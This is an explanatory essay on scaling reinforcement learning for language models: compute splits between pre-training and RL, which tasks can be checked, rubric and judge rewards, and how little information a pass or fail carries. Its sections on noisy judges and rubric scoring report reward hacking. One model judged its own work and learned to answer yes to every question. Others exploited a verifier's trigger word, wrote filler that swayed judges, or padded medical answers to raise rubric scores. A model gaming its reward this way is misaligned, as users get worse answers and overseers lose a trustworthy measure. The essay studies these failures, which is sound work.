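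For reinforcement learning, Shen and colleagues used GRPO on another 62,300 puzzles. A model received a reward of 1 if it found every move of the solution and 0 otherwise. They tested the models on new puzzles of the same kind, sorted into five levels of difficulty. They left the hardest level out of the overall scores because the models rarely solved those puzzles.

They ran reinforcement learning on models with 20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters. For each size they started from 8 to 11 checkpoints, copies of the model saved after different amounts of pre-training, giving 36 combinations of pre-training and reinforcement learning in all. They measured compute in FLOPs.

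With a small total budget, pass@1 was highest when nearly all the compute went to pre-training. Starting reinforcement learning (RL) early left more compute for it, but not enough to make up for the weaker starting model. With larger budgets, the best runs spent a larger share of their compute on RL. For the model with 20 million parameters, that share rose from 5% to 32%.

Shen and colleagues summarised the runs in one formula:

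*R* = *f*(*L*) + *g*(*N*, *T*) × (log₁₀ *C* − log₁₀ *C*ref)

*R* is the predicted pass@1 after *C* FLOPs of reinforcement learning. *L* is the pre-training loss on games the model has not seen, *N* the number of parameters and *T* the number of pre-training tokens. *C*ref is a fixed reference amount of compute, 10²⁰ FLOPs, and the bracket equals zero when *C* = *C*ref.

The term *f*(*L*) is therefore the score at the reference amount of reinforcement learning, and it depends only on the pre-training loss. Shen and colleagues found that runs with lower pre-training loss almost always had higher scores at this reference amount, with a rank correlation of −0.99. Pre-training loss was a weaker predictor of the scores models had before reinforcement learning.

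*g*(*N*, *T*) is the number of points that each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning adds. It rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of pre-training tokens (correlation 0.84). At a given number of tokens, larger models also improve slightly faster.

Pre-training thus raises the score at a given amount of reinforcement learning and also makes further reinforcement learning more productive. Suppose one checkpoint has *f* = 50% and *g* = 5 points, and another with more pre-training has *f* = 60% and *g* = 8 points. At 10¹⁸ FLOPs of reinforcement learning, they score 40% and 44%. At 10²⁰ FLOPs, they score 50% and 60%, so the gap grows from 4 points to 10.

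In the formula, improvement rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, which approximates the middle of the S-shaped curve. Shen and colleagues chose this approximation because most of their runs ended too early to show a ceiling. Only the runs with 20 million parameters went far enough to fit the whole curve, and in those runs the ceiling could also be predicted from pre-training loss. The straight line fails on easy puzzles that a strong model has almost mastered, so the team fitted the formula on puzzles of intermediate difficulty.

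This may also explain an earlier result from *EvoLM* (Qi and colleagues, 2025), which varied the compute for several training stages and found that the gains from post-training can level off as pre-training and reinforcement learning grow. Shen and colleagues propose that extra pre-training lowers the loss by less and less, and so adds less and less to the final score, rather than making the model harder to improve.

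### The best split

Shen and colleagues combined their formula with the Chinchilla law, which predicts pre-training loss from the number of parameters and tokens, so that they could calculate a model's score without training it. For 13 model sizes and 260 budgets, up to 10²¹ FLOPs, they tried 400 ways of dividing the compute and kept the best. The best RL share rose from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to 28% for one with 680 million. These shares are calculated from the fitted formula, but the scores it predicts agree closely with the best scores that Shen and colleagues measured.

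A short argument explains what such a share means. At the best split, one more FLOP must add the same amount to the score whichever stage receives it, since otherwise moving compute across would help. When gains follow the logarithm of compute, the value of one more FLOP in a stage is proportional to that stage's gain per tenfold increase, divided by the compute already in it. At the best split, therefore:

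RL compute ÷ pre-training compute = RL gain per tenfold increase ÷ pre-training gain per tenfold increase

When reinforcement learning (RL) has a 28% share of training compute, it gets about 0.39 times as much as pre-training, so a tenfold increase in RL compute at that point is worth 0.39 times as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, if both gains are measured at the current slope. For a 20% share, the ratio is 0.25. The best share can rise with the budget because the loss falls more and more slowly as pre-training continues, while the gain from RL grows with the number of pre-training tokens.

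A developer can therefore be right to devote a growing share of compute to reinforcement learning, even if a tenfold increase there improves a model less than a tenfold increase in pre-training would. This is compatible with Ord's claim that reinforcement learning scales worse than pre-training.

The result for pass@16 was different. In the smallest of the four models, it rose quickly at the start of reinforcement learning and slowly afterwards. In the larger models it stayed almost flat, and in some runs it fell slightly. Extra pre-training often raised pass@16 more than the same compute spent on reinforcement learning. The best split of compute on these puzzles therefore depends on whether one counts the first attempt or the best of sixteen.

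### How the choice of moves changed

Shen and colleagues used chess to find out why pass@1 and pass@16 diverged. For each position, they had the model write 128 chains of thought and averaged the probability it gave each legal move after each chain. They compared these averages before and after reinforcement learning.

If reinforcement learning only sharpened the model's existing probabilities, the new probabilities would be the old ones raised to some power above 1 and rescaled to add up to 1. For example, squaring probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% gives 78%, 20% and 2%. The most likely option becomes more likely, and the order stays the same. On average the models did become sharper in this way, but the fit was only moderate and the power varied widely between positions.

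Shen and colleagues therefore sorted the changes by what happened to the correct move. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened a correct move that was already among the model's top three. Two other changes were more common on hard puzzles. In one, a correct move with a probability below 5% rose into the top three. In the other, the correct move stayed outside the top three, and the wrong move that the model already preferred became even more likely.

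Gains of the first two kinds raise pass@1. Strengthening a wrong favourite lowers pass@1 only a little, since the model would probably have failed anyway, but it makes later attempts more likely to repeat the same mistake. This can cancel out the effect of newly found moves on pass@16. Researchers disagree about whether finding such moves counts as a new ability. At least in chess, rare moves rising into the top three suggest that reinforcement learning does more than strengthen the moves a model already favours.

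The chains of thought also improved. In two models that Shen and colleagues examined closely, with 20 and 50 million parameters, the proposed moves got better and the models more often chose the best move they had considered. The models considered more alternatives at each point but did not look further ahead, and still struggled with continuations of more than five moves.

### From chess to mathematics

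Shen and colleagues tested whether the pattern holds for ordinary text by pre-training a language model with 1 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens, 70% of them from web pages about mathematics. They saved 14 checkpoints between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens. They then fine-tuned each checkpoint on worked solutions and trained it with reinforcement learning on 24,900 mathematics problems.

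Checkpoints with a lower pre-training loss again scored higher on new problems after the same amount of reinforcement learning (RL), and those pre-trained on more tokens improved faster. This supports both terms of the formula outside chess. However, the experiment used a single model size and did not search over budgets, so it does not test the finding that the best share of compute for RL rises with scale.

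Shen and colleagues caution against applying their numbers to language models. Chess has a tiny vocabulary and exact verification, and it requires no knowledge of the world. Their largest simulated budget is also less than 1/3,000 of the compute used to pre-train Beam. The rough conversion to FLOPs above puts Beam's RL share near 28% as well, but the scale and subject differ so much that this agreement is no evidence that Reflection chose the best split.

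The results are even less informative about breadth. "Best" here means the highest score on chess puzzles, the same kind of task that the models practised during reinforcement learning. The pre-training was also all chess, so the calculation leaves out a benefit of pre-training on ordinary text, which would teach a language model about history, law or biology.

The rule for the best split gives an idea of how much this could matter. Suppose that reinforcement learning (RL) improved some group of untrained tasks only a fifth as much as the trained ones, while pre-training improved both groups equally. For the untrained tasks, the ratio of 0.39 would fall to about 0.08, and the best RL share would fall from 28% to roughly 7%. If the gains transferred in full, the best share would stay at 28%. Shen and colleagues tested their models only on chess, so we can't tell from their experiments which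 case is closer to the truth.

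## Which tasks can be checked, and attempts to widen the range

Chess puzzles suit RLVR unusually well. Each has a known solution that a program can check instantly, and a model can attempt the same position as often as the developer likes. Most paid work lacks at least one of these properties. How much that limits reinforcement learning depends on which properties matter and whether developers can supply the missing ones.

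In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei compares the effort of solving a task with the effort of checking it. A sudoku takes a while to solve but seconds to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do. Some tasks are harder to check than to do. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but it would take years to find out whether it is good for people.

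Preparation can make a task easier to check. A competition maths problem becomes trivial to check once somebody has written an answer key, and a coding problem becomes easy to check once somebody has written thorough tests. The same answer key or tests then work for every later attempt.

Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He has five properties in mind:

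- everyone agrees on what a good solution is
- checking a solution takes seconds
- a system can check many solutions at once
- the result of the check closely follows the quality of the solution
- the check can rank solutions as well as pass or fail them

Wei's evidence is that most proposed AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has since solved them. This evidence is weaker than it seems because, as he also notes, a benchmark without the first four properties would have struggled to become popular, so there are few hard-to-check benchmarks to compare with.

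Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, has a shorter list, which the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes on his blog. The environment has to be resettable, so that the model can start again; efficient, so that it can make many attempts; and rewardable, so that an automatic process can score each one. The first two requirements concern the attempts themselves, whereas Wei's properties all concern checking.

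Dwarkesh Patel, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026), calls a task "grindable" if developers can run many attempts in parallel against a simulator that they can replay exactly. Exact replay helps with GRPO, which compares each attempt's score with the average of its group. If eight attempts to book a flight began with different numbers of seats left, a booking might fail because of the seats available rather than anything the model did.

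Applied to five tasks, these conditions give roughly the following picture:

| Task | What could serve as the check | Wait for the result | Repeating the attempt from the same start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | A proof-checking program such as Lean | Seconds or minutes | Easy |
| Code change | The project's tests | Minutes | Easy, in identical copies of the project |
| Online purchase | Whether the right order exists | Minutes | Hard in a real shop, easy in a copy of one |
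| Legal case | The court's decision | Months or years | Impossible |
| New business | Profit | Years | Impossible |

Formal proof comes closest to meeting every condition, but Lean certifies only that a proof establishes a formal statement. Somebody still has to translate the original problem into that statement correctly. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies on faulty verifiers, cites an audit of five formal-proof benchmarks that reported 4,833 problems, including vacuous statements and statements that nobody could prove. Tests for code leave more unchecked, and poor code can pass them.

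A legal case takes a long time to decide, and the decision is a noisy measure of the lawyer's work because a well-argued case can lose on its facts. Nobody can rerun the trial with a different opening speech to see what difference it makes. A business has the same problem over a longer period, with thousands of decisions contributing to a single result.

### Why computer use improved more slowly than coding

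Buying an item online is an example of computer use, in which a model operates ordinary software through the screen. Patel finds it odd that computer use has improved much more slowly than coding, because its results are easy to check, for example by confirming that the right item was ordered.

Patel's explanation is that computer use is hard to practise at scale. For a coding task, a developer can give a thousand agents identical copies of a project and have them all try to add the same feature. But a thousand agents can't practise the same checkout on Amazon, because Amazon would detect and block them. Developers can build copies of Gmail, Slack and other applications for practice, but he says this is very labour-intensive.

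He also mentions two other explanations. Pre-training includes far less good multimodal data than text, so models may be worse at understanding screens. Video also quickly fills the context, the amount of material a model can take into account at once, because one hour uses about a million tokens.

If the lack of simulators is the main obstacle, a model that gets many of them should improve without any new pre-training. *UI-Mate* (2026), from the Chinese company Tencent, comes close to testing this. The team built a system that generates practice tasks, each with an instruction, the applications and files it needs, and a program that inspects the computer afterwards to check whether the task succeeded. The team then trained an existing model, Qwen3.6-27B, on these tasks. On the team's own benchmark of 100 long office tasks across 41 applications, the share completed rose from 23.3% to 41.0%.

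That fits Patel's explanation, but it doesn't rule out the shortage of multimodal data as a cause. Before reinforcement learning, the team fine-tuned the model on recorded attempts, which gave it more practice but also many more examples of screens. Video seems less important here, since the agent works from a screenshot after each step and keeps only a limited amount of its recent history.

Some failures have another cause. *UI-Mate* argues that short instructions leave out how a particular user wants the work done, and extra practice in a simulator would not supply that. One recorded demonstration for each of 33 office tasks raised the model's success rate from 17.2% to 35.4%. However, each demonstration was a successful run of the same task, so it also showed the model much of the solution.

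### The cost of building environments

Environments cost a lot to build but can then be used for any number of attempts. Patel says laboratories spend billions of dollars on them. He expects copies of applications to become much cheaper once models can write them, and notes that rebuilding a whole application also gives models good practice in coding. Coding environments can already be very cheap to repair. Gupta and Joshi cite an automated process that fixed 9 of 11 exploitable coding tasks for $3.60.

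Developers also tend to build the tasks that are easiest to set up. The *UI-Mate* report notes that automatic production therefore yields many short tasks in a single application, and few long tasks that require the model to move information between applications or recover from a mistake. The team warns that training on this mixture encourages narrow habits, and it tracks which skills its tasks cover so that it can add the missing ones. Some narrowing can therefore occur even in a field where every task can be checked.

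### Comparing answers by meaning

Supporters of reinforcement learning answer these limits more broadly by arguing that it can work without an exact check. The smallest change is to keep the known answer and replace only the program that compares the model's answer with it. A simple program may treat 1/2 and 0.5 as different. According to one study in Gupta and Joshi's survey, rule-based checkers accept 86% to 93% of correct answers in mathematics but only 35% to 58% in general science, where a right answer can take many more forms.

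*Crossing the Reward Bridge* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2026) replaced rule-based rewards with a generative verifier, a language model that judges whether an answer agrees with a reference answer. The verifier gives a probability as the reward rather than a strict 0 or 1. Using a verifier with seven billion parameters, the researchers trained a model of the same size that outperformed Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which is ten times as large, by 8.6%. They also found that rule-based rewards could work less well as they added more free-form questions from different subjects, whereas the verifier's rewards worked with reference answers from experts, web users and other language models.

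This makes most questions with a known answer usable for training, whatever the subject. It doesn't help with requests for advice or short stories, which have no reference answer that a good response has to match.

### Checklists and partial credit

For open-ended requests, developers can break quality down into separate criteria. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple version. Before training, a language model turns each request into a checklist of yes-or-no questions. During training, the model being trained writes several responses to each request. A second language model judges each response by answering the checklist questions, and the reward is the fraction answered yes.

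Their example is a request for exactly three bullet points that mention Paris and avoid the word "travel". A response that meets two of these three requirements receives a reward of 2/3. Suppose four responses meet two, two, one and none of the requirements. A strict pass-or-fail reward would give all four zero, and the model would learn nothing from them. With partial credit, the rewards are 0.67, 0.67, 0.33 and 0, and GRPO's formula gives advantages of +0.90, +0.90, −0.30 and −1.51. The model can now learn from the responses, but the update favours two that each miss a requirement.

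A rubric is a checklist whose criteria can have different weights. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had language models write 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 40,000 questions in medicine and science. The reward is

reward = sum of the weights of the criteria met ÷ sum of all the weights

where an essential criterion has a weight of 1, an important one 0.7 and an optional one 0.3. Avoiding a listed mistake counts for 0.9. RLVR is the special case with one criterion, that the answer is correct. Writing a rubric takes far less work than copying an application, but using it takes more computing. With 16 responses to each question, judging every criterion separately requires between 112 and 320 verdicts per question.

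Gunjal and colleagues compared rubrics with asking a judge to rate each response from 1 to 10. Training with rubrics raised scores by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and by up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. Their best method showed the judge the whole rubric and asked for a single rating, rather than adding up weights. In a smaller experiment, model-written rubrics led to a HealthBench score of 35.9% when the model had a reference answer and 32.0% when it did not, compared with 34.8% for human-written rubrics. The method therefore still benefits from a reference answer or a human rubric writer.

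Dash and colleagues measured how much is lost when a judge replaces an exact check. They used instructions that a program can verify, such as length limits and required words, but hid the program's verdicts from the model during training. Training with a checklist and judge instead raised the model's score on IFEval, a benchmark of such instructions, from 73.9% to 85.0%. Training with the exact program raised it to 88.9%, so the checklist and judge achieved about three quarters of the gain from exact checking.

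Splitting the request into separate requirements made the judge more accurate. It recognised only 55% of the responses that met every requirement when it judged them whole, but 86% of met requirements when it judged each one separately. It was no better at catching failures, and still passed about 29% of unmet requirements.

The result also depended on using a judge stronger than the model being trained. With the starting model as a fixed judge, the IFEval score did not improve. When the model being trained judged its own responses, so that the judge also changed during training, its score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% within 400 steps. It had learned to answer yes to almost every question about its own work, which was an easier way to raise its reward. With several safeguards against this, the score reached 77.0%.

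IFEval made these comparisons possible because its instructions have exact checks, so success on it is only indirect evidence about tasks without such checks.

### Reinforcement learning on writing

Writing is a harder test. Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, trained models on 13,000 requests for writing, instruction following and help with decisions. Their reward combined a rubric score, a judge's overall rating and, where a request included something like a word limit, the result of a program that checked it. The training contained no mathematics or science problems aimed at reasoning, but they tested reasoning before and after:

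| Test | Qwen3-30B-A3B before | After | GLM-4.7-Flash before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creative Writing v3 | 77.3 | 82.6 | 80.4 | 83.3 |
| WritingBench | 74.4 | 79.2 | 76.3 | 81.4 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 96.4 | 96.6 | 95.5 | 96.1 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 62.8 | 62.1 | 51.6 | 58.7 |
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 80.7 | 81.3 | 90.1 | 92.7 |

Both models improved at writing, and neither lost much at reasoning. Developers can therefore add this kind of training without an obvious loss elsewhere, at least at this scale. In a separate comparison on a smaller model, training with the rubric alone raised the WritingBench score from 50.4 to 57.9, while training with the overall rating alone raised it to 53.2.

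Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) began *R2-Write* by asking why long reasoning helps so little with writing. Turning on Qwen3-8B's reasoning mode raised its score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, from 20.9 to 67.3, but raised its WritingBench score only from 71.2 to 71.8. On writing tasks, reasoning models mostly planned and seldom went back to check or correct a draft.

They therefore fine-tuned the model on 3,000 examples of reasoning that found faults in a draft and fixed them, which raised its WritingBench score from 71.8 to 80.7. Reinforcement learning with a language model as judge then raised it to 83.8, so most of the gain came from imitating the examples. The final AIME score was 64.8, below the starting score by less than one problem out of 30.

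Judges tend to be more useful when they compare two texts than when they rate one. In the same work, reinforcement learning without the special examples reached 78.4 on WritingBench when the judge compared each text with a good reference, but 73.4 when it rated each text. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on an open model, describes the same approach to reinforcement learning in a full-scale system, where programs score the checkable tasks and a judge compares other responses with a fixed reference. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, cites work in which mixing exact rewards on closed questions with rubric rewards on open ones outperformed either alone.

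### Noisy judges

A judge can wrongly accept a bad response or wrongly reject a good one. If it rejects good responses at rate *n* and accepts bad ones at rate *m*, a good response earns the reward with probability 1 − *n* and a bad one with probability *m*. The average advantage of being right is therefore

1 − *n* − *m*

instead of 1. Gupta and Joshi report a rule-based checker that rejected 10.4% of correct maths answers and accepted no wrong ones, which leaves 0.90 of the original difference. A language model judging the same benchmark rejected 16.2% and accepted 33.6%, which leaves 0.50.

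If such errors are random, they mostly slow learning. In one study in the survey, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, and the model still reached 72.0% on a maths benchmark, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. Errors that a model can learn to trigger are far more damaging. In a controlled experiment on arithmetic, a model trained with a verifier that wrongly accepted answers containing "python" solved 0.6% of problems, compared with 85.6% under a correct verifier. Another model was trained against a judge that was easily swayed by phrases typical of reasoning, and eventually 94% of its outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:".

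Rubric judges make exploitable errors too. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. At regular intervals, three leading models rechecked the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met. On medical questions, the share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training with the weak judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the stronger one. Often the training judge had accepted a response that met only part of a criterion.

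This casts some doubt on the HealthBench gains that Gunjal and colleagues reported, because they used GPT-4o-mini both to judge responses in training and to grade the final test. Their smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond is more reliable because that test has fixed answers.

A better judge can't make up for a rubric that omits something important. Mahmoud and colleagues found that even when a model was trained with the stronger judge, models judging without a rubric preferred its responses from before training. Its responses after training were more complete, but less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

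### How adding up criteria goes wrong

The weighted sum can also score a response that misses the essential criterion above one that meets it. Suppose a parent asks about a very sick baby, and the rubric has one essential criterion (tell the parent to call an ambulance), one important criterion (list the danger signs) and two optional ones (mention fluids and rest). With the weights above, the maximum score is 2.3. A response that covers everything except the ambulance scores 1.3/2.3, or 0.57, while one that says only to call an ambulance scores 1/2.3, or 0.43.

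*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows this effect in medical training. The model's score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on the kind of rubric used in training, but fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on separate criteria that physicians wrote to test whether a response was appropriate. When a user wrote only that their baby had a fever, the trained model replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. In a test on responses from the untrained model, naming an extra medical item raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9.

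The proposed remedy is to group related criteria and give credit only if a response meets every criterion in a group. In the example, one group could contain the ambulance and the danger signs, and the other the fluids and rest. The score of the response without the ambulance would then fall from 0.57 to 0.26. But the response that says only to call an ambulance would score zero, so grouping gives up some of the partial credit that made rubrics useful. In the experiment, grouping combined with explicit conditions for failure raised the appropriateness score from 26.0 to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's 54.1. A language model, rather than the physicians themselves, applied the physicians' criteria to produce these scores.

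Training did not do the same harm in other subjects. Two language models compared responses without a rubric, and both nearly always chose the trained model's creative writing over the untrained model's. Both also chose its dialogue more often, but by smaller margins. They disagreed on science. Scoring responses by adding up criteria probably does the most harm when one decision matters much more than the rest, as in an emergency.

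Agreement between language models is also limited evidence of quality. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) finds that judges that reason before deciding are harder to fool in obvious ways. Models trained against them still reached high scores by writing text that misled both these judges and others they had not trained with. The same text did well on Arena-Hard, a popular benchmark graded by a language model. Adding more judges may help less than expected, since Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models made such similar errors that their votes were equivalent to about two independent ones.

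### Slow outcomes and matters of taste

Generative verifiers have made it possible to train models on questions with known answers in almost any subject, and checklists work well when a request consists of separate requirements that a judge can recognise. Training models to use computers is becoming easier as developers automate the building of environments. Tasks whose results arrive slowly and only once have benefited much less.

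A rubric can score a slow task quickly only by replacing the outcome with a prediction of it. A grader can check whether a legal argument cites the right precedents and answers the other side's main points, but not whether it would have won. Training on that rubric teaches a model what the rubric's author believes wins cases. This may be valuable, but if the author is wrong, the training will not reveal it.

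Patel gives winning elections and trading profitably as further examples. Trading is a partial exception because a developer can replay old prices, though these don't react to the model's trades. A developer can't replay an election this way, and a simulated electorate would again contain its designer's beliefs about voters. Patel concludes that models will have to learn such skills from small amounts of real experience, including from their work after release.

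Writing can be judged quickly on matters of taste, but people disagree about what is good. Liu, Zhang and colleagues separate faults that a judge can identify, such as repetition, wrong citations and misreading the request, from aesthetic and cultural preferences, which have no right answer. Rubrics can reduce the faults, but for preferences the reward reflects the judge's taste. The benchmarks that measure the improvement usually rely on language models too. Weng and colleagues asked three people to compare texts without knowing which model had written them, but they treat the comparison as a sanity check because it was so small. A much larger trial with human readers would be needed to establish whether higher writing scores mean that people prefer the writing.

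## How much a model learns from a pass or a fail

Even a perfect verifier gives a model very little information, because it returns only a pass or a fail after the model has written thousands of tokens. Pre-training shows the model the correct next token at every step. In an October 2025 essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Toby Ord argued that this difference may make models less general as developers move compute into reinforcement learning.

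### Counting bits

In information theory, an event to which a model assigns probability *p* carries −log₂ *p* bits, so less likely events carry more information and a fair coin toss carries one bit. If a vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and all are equally likely, learning the next one gives 16.6 bits. Ord takes 16 bits as the rough maximum for a token of pre-training text. Once a model has learned how common each token is, the figure drops to about 11. Late in pre-training, the context makes most tokens fairly predictable, and Ord estimates that about 3 bits remain. John Schulman, in Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), puts the figure nearer to 1.

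A pass or a fail carries at most one bit, however long the attempt. DeepSeek's R1 used about 12,000 tokens on each AIME problem, so Ord took 10,000 as a reasonable length for a reasoning task. For work that takes a person an hour or two, he guessed a million. The ceilings are then:

| Length of attempt | Most information per token in reinforcement learning | Pre-training at 3 bits per token offers |
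|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tokens | 0.0001 bits | 30,000 times as much |
| 1,000,000 tokens | 0.000001 bits | 3 million times as much |

A model that works through a million tokens and then learns that it has failed may get a third of the information in one token of ordinary text. At Schulman's figure of 1 bit per token, ordinary text would provide 10,000 times as much information per token as a pass or fail after 10,000 tokens, and a million times as much as one after a million tokens.

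Beam was pre-trained on 23.8 trillion tokens of text, which offered about 71 trillion bits at 3 bits per token. Its reinforcement learning used 100 million rollouts. If each received a single pass or fail, they offered at most 100 million bits, or 12.5 megabytes. That is about 700,000 times less than pre-training offered, although reinforcement learning took more GPU-hours.

Schulman shows why a longer rollout doesn't give the model more information about what the task rewards. Policy-gradient methods such as GRPO compute each update by multiplying two quantities. The first is the direction in which the parameters would have to move to make the rollout more likely, which depends only on the model and what it wrote. The second is the advantage, a single number, and the verifier's result affects the update only through it. The update therefore can't contain more information about what the task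 rewards than the advantage does. Schulman adds that this limit may not apply to other kinds of reinforcement learning. For example, a model also trained to predict what its environment does next could learn much more from each attempt.

### When the result is predictable

An attempt yields a full bit only if success and failure are equally likely. If the model succeeds with probability *p*, the average information from one attempt is the binary entropy:

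*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

| Success rate | Bits from a pass | Bits from a fail | Average bits per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 0.15 | 3.32 | 0.47 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 6.64 | 0.08 |

When a model succeeds 99% of the time, a failure is very informative but happens only once in a hundred attempts. The model needs about 12 attempts to get as much information as one attempt gives at a 50% success rate. Ord points out that this makes it expensive to train for the reliability above 99% that many practical uses require. The average information per attempt is the same at a 10% success rate as at 90%, and the same at 1% as at 99%, but at the low rates passes are the rare, informative results.

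A pass rate of 50% doesn't guarantee that each result gives the model a full bit of information. A judge that tossed a coin would pass half of all attempts, but the model would learn nothing from its verdicts. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) makes this point about human comparisons, where an even split can mean that the two answers are equally good or that the annotators weren't paying attention.

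### From little information to little breadth

Reinforcement learning has succeeded in mathematics and programming, which needs explaining if it supplies so little information. Ord's "best guess" is that the shortage limits how broadly a model improves, but not how good it gets at the tasks it is trained on.

Pre-training text covered thousands of subjects that developers hadn't thought of for every one they cared about. Ord's examples include fashion advice, the politics of the Ming dynasty and Harry Potter fan fiction. A better benchmark score therefore tended to come with improvements in untested areas, and users of GPT-3 and GPT-4 found abilities that OpenAI hadn't known about. Reinforcement learning has improved models on the topics that laboratories selected for it. Ord hypothesises that high scores on those topics will become a less and less reliable guide to performance on other topics.

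He supports this with DeepMind's game-playing agents, which reinforcement learning made far better than people at Atari games and Go. DeepMind had hoped that an agent could use what it learned from one Atari game in others, but training on one game usually made it harder to learn another. Its Go agent could not have played even noughts and crosses.

Unlike language models, the Atari agents started with no knowledge. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an essay that its author labels speculative, argues that reinforcement learning had to teach them everything, including how to interpret the screen. A language model starts with broad knowledge from pre-training and may need only a small adjustment. A language model trained on Go would have read the rules of noughts and crosses, a game the Go agent had never encountered.

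The Go example also doesn't show that scarce information causes narrowness. DeepMind's later Go agents, such as AlphaGo Zero, were just as narrow, even though they learned at every move to match the move probabilities from a search, a far richer signal than the result of the game. The chess models of Shen and colleagues were also limited to chess, even though they received a signal on every token of pre-training. In each case, the narrow range of training material is enough to explain the narrow result.

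The speculative essay draws the same conclusion about language models. Like Patel in his interview with Sutskever, it attributes the breadth of pre-training to the range of the text rather than to better generalisation. On this view, reinforcement learning is narrow because of which tasks are selected, and a denser reward on the same tasks would not broaden it.

### How far a few bits can go

Ord cautions that his figures are upper bounds and that some bits are more useful than others. Much of the information in pre-training text is of little use, such as the exact wording of a hasty forum comment. Some of it is random, so no model could learn to predict it. In contrast, whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always relevant to the task.

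Experience supports this caution. According to the speculative essay, reinforcement learning often produces strong gains within ten training steps, which would be almost impossible in pre-training. Fine-tuning a model on its own successful rollouts gives it a signal on every token, yet works less well. The essay argues that this is because most tokens in a rollout have little to do with whether it succeeded, so learning to predict all of them buries the useful signal in noise.

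Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, tested how small an update could be by freezing a seven-billion-parameter model and training only 13 numbers, which together shifted the whole network along fixed directions. The 13 numbers take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits. Reinforcement learning on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, raised the model's score from 76% to 91%. Supervised fine-tuning with the same 13 numbers reached only 83%.

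The team trained the model on 7,500 problems three times, with four attempts at each problem each time, which produced 90,000 passes or fails. Each result gives at most one bit of information, so together they could give at most 90,000 bits. The finished update could store only 208 bits, about 0.2% of that maximum, but this was enough to raise the model's score by 15 points.

Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge to solve these problems and needed only a change of style, such as writing longer answers. The model may also have seen similar problems in pre-training, since a Llama model barely improved with fewer than five adjustable numbers. All their tests were in mathematics, so they show that a few bits can produce a large gain on the kind of task used in training, but not how far that gain extends to other kinds.

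Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, turned small updates into an advantage. They proved a lower limit on how well a trained model will do on new problems drawn from the same source as its training problems. The limit is the model's score in training minus a penalty, and the main part of the penalty is roughly

√(*C* × 0.69 ÷ 2*m*)

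where *C* is the number of bits needed to describe the update and *m* is the number of training problems. With 456,285 maths problems, an update of 10,000 bits has a penalty of about 9 percentage points. An update of ten million bits would have a penalty of more than 200 points, which makes the guarantee worthless.

Zhu and colleagues compressed their updates, which let them guarantee accuracy 9 to 51 points above the untrained model's in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. An update with little room for information can't store hundreds of thousands of answers, so a high training score means it has captured something the problems share. The guarantee doesn't hold for new problems from a different source unless developers have labelled examples from that source too. It therefore addresses the worry about memorisation but not Ord's worry about breadth.

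### Denser training signals

Developers can also make each attempt more informative. Partial credit is the simplest way, but it raises the maximum information per attempt only slightly. A score out of ten tests has 11 possible values, so it carries at most log₂ 11, or about 3.5 bits. A score that adds up twenty equally weighted pass-or-fail criteria carries at most 4.4 bits. Ord notes that a reward stored as a 32-bit number could in theory carry 32 bits, but he doubts a model could extract more than a few useful bits.

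Scoring the parts of an attempt separately may help more than this count suggests. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (2026) analyses a simplified setting in which the learner gets a pass or a fail for each segment of an attempt. It proves that the reward lost while learning can grow exponentially with segment length, whatever algorithm is used. Cutting the attempt into more segments therefore speeds up learning.

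On-policy distillation goes much further by giving a signal on every token. The model being trained, called the student, writes a rollout as in reinforcement learning. A stronger model, the teacher, then reads it and calculates the probability with which it would have written each token itself. In the version that Kevin Lu describes in Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), the reward for each token is

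log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability)

If the student gives a token a probability of 50% and the teacher gives it 5%, the reward is −2.3. In Lu's example, a student treated a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic and overlooked that they would melt. The teacher penalised the tokens where the reasoning went wrong, but not the wrong final answer, because that was predictable from the preceding text.

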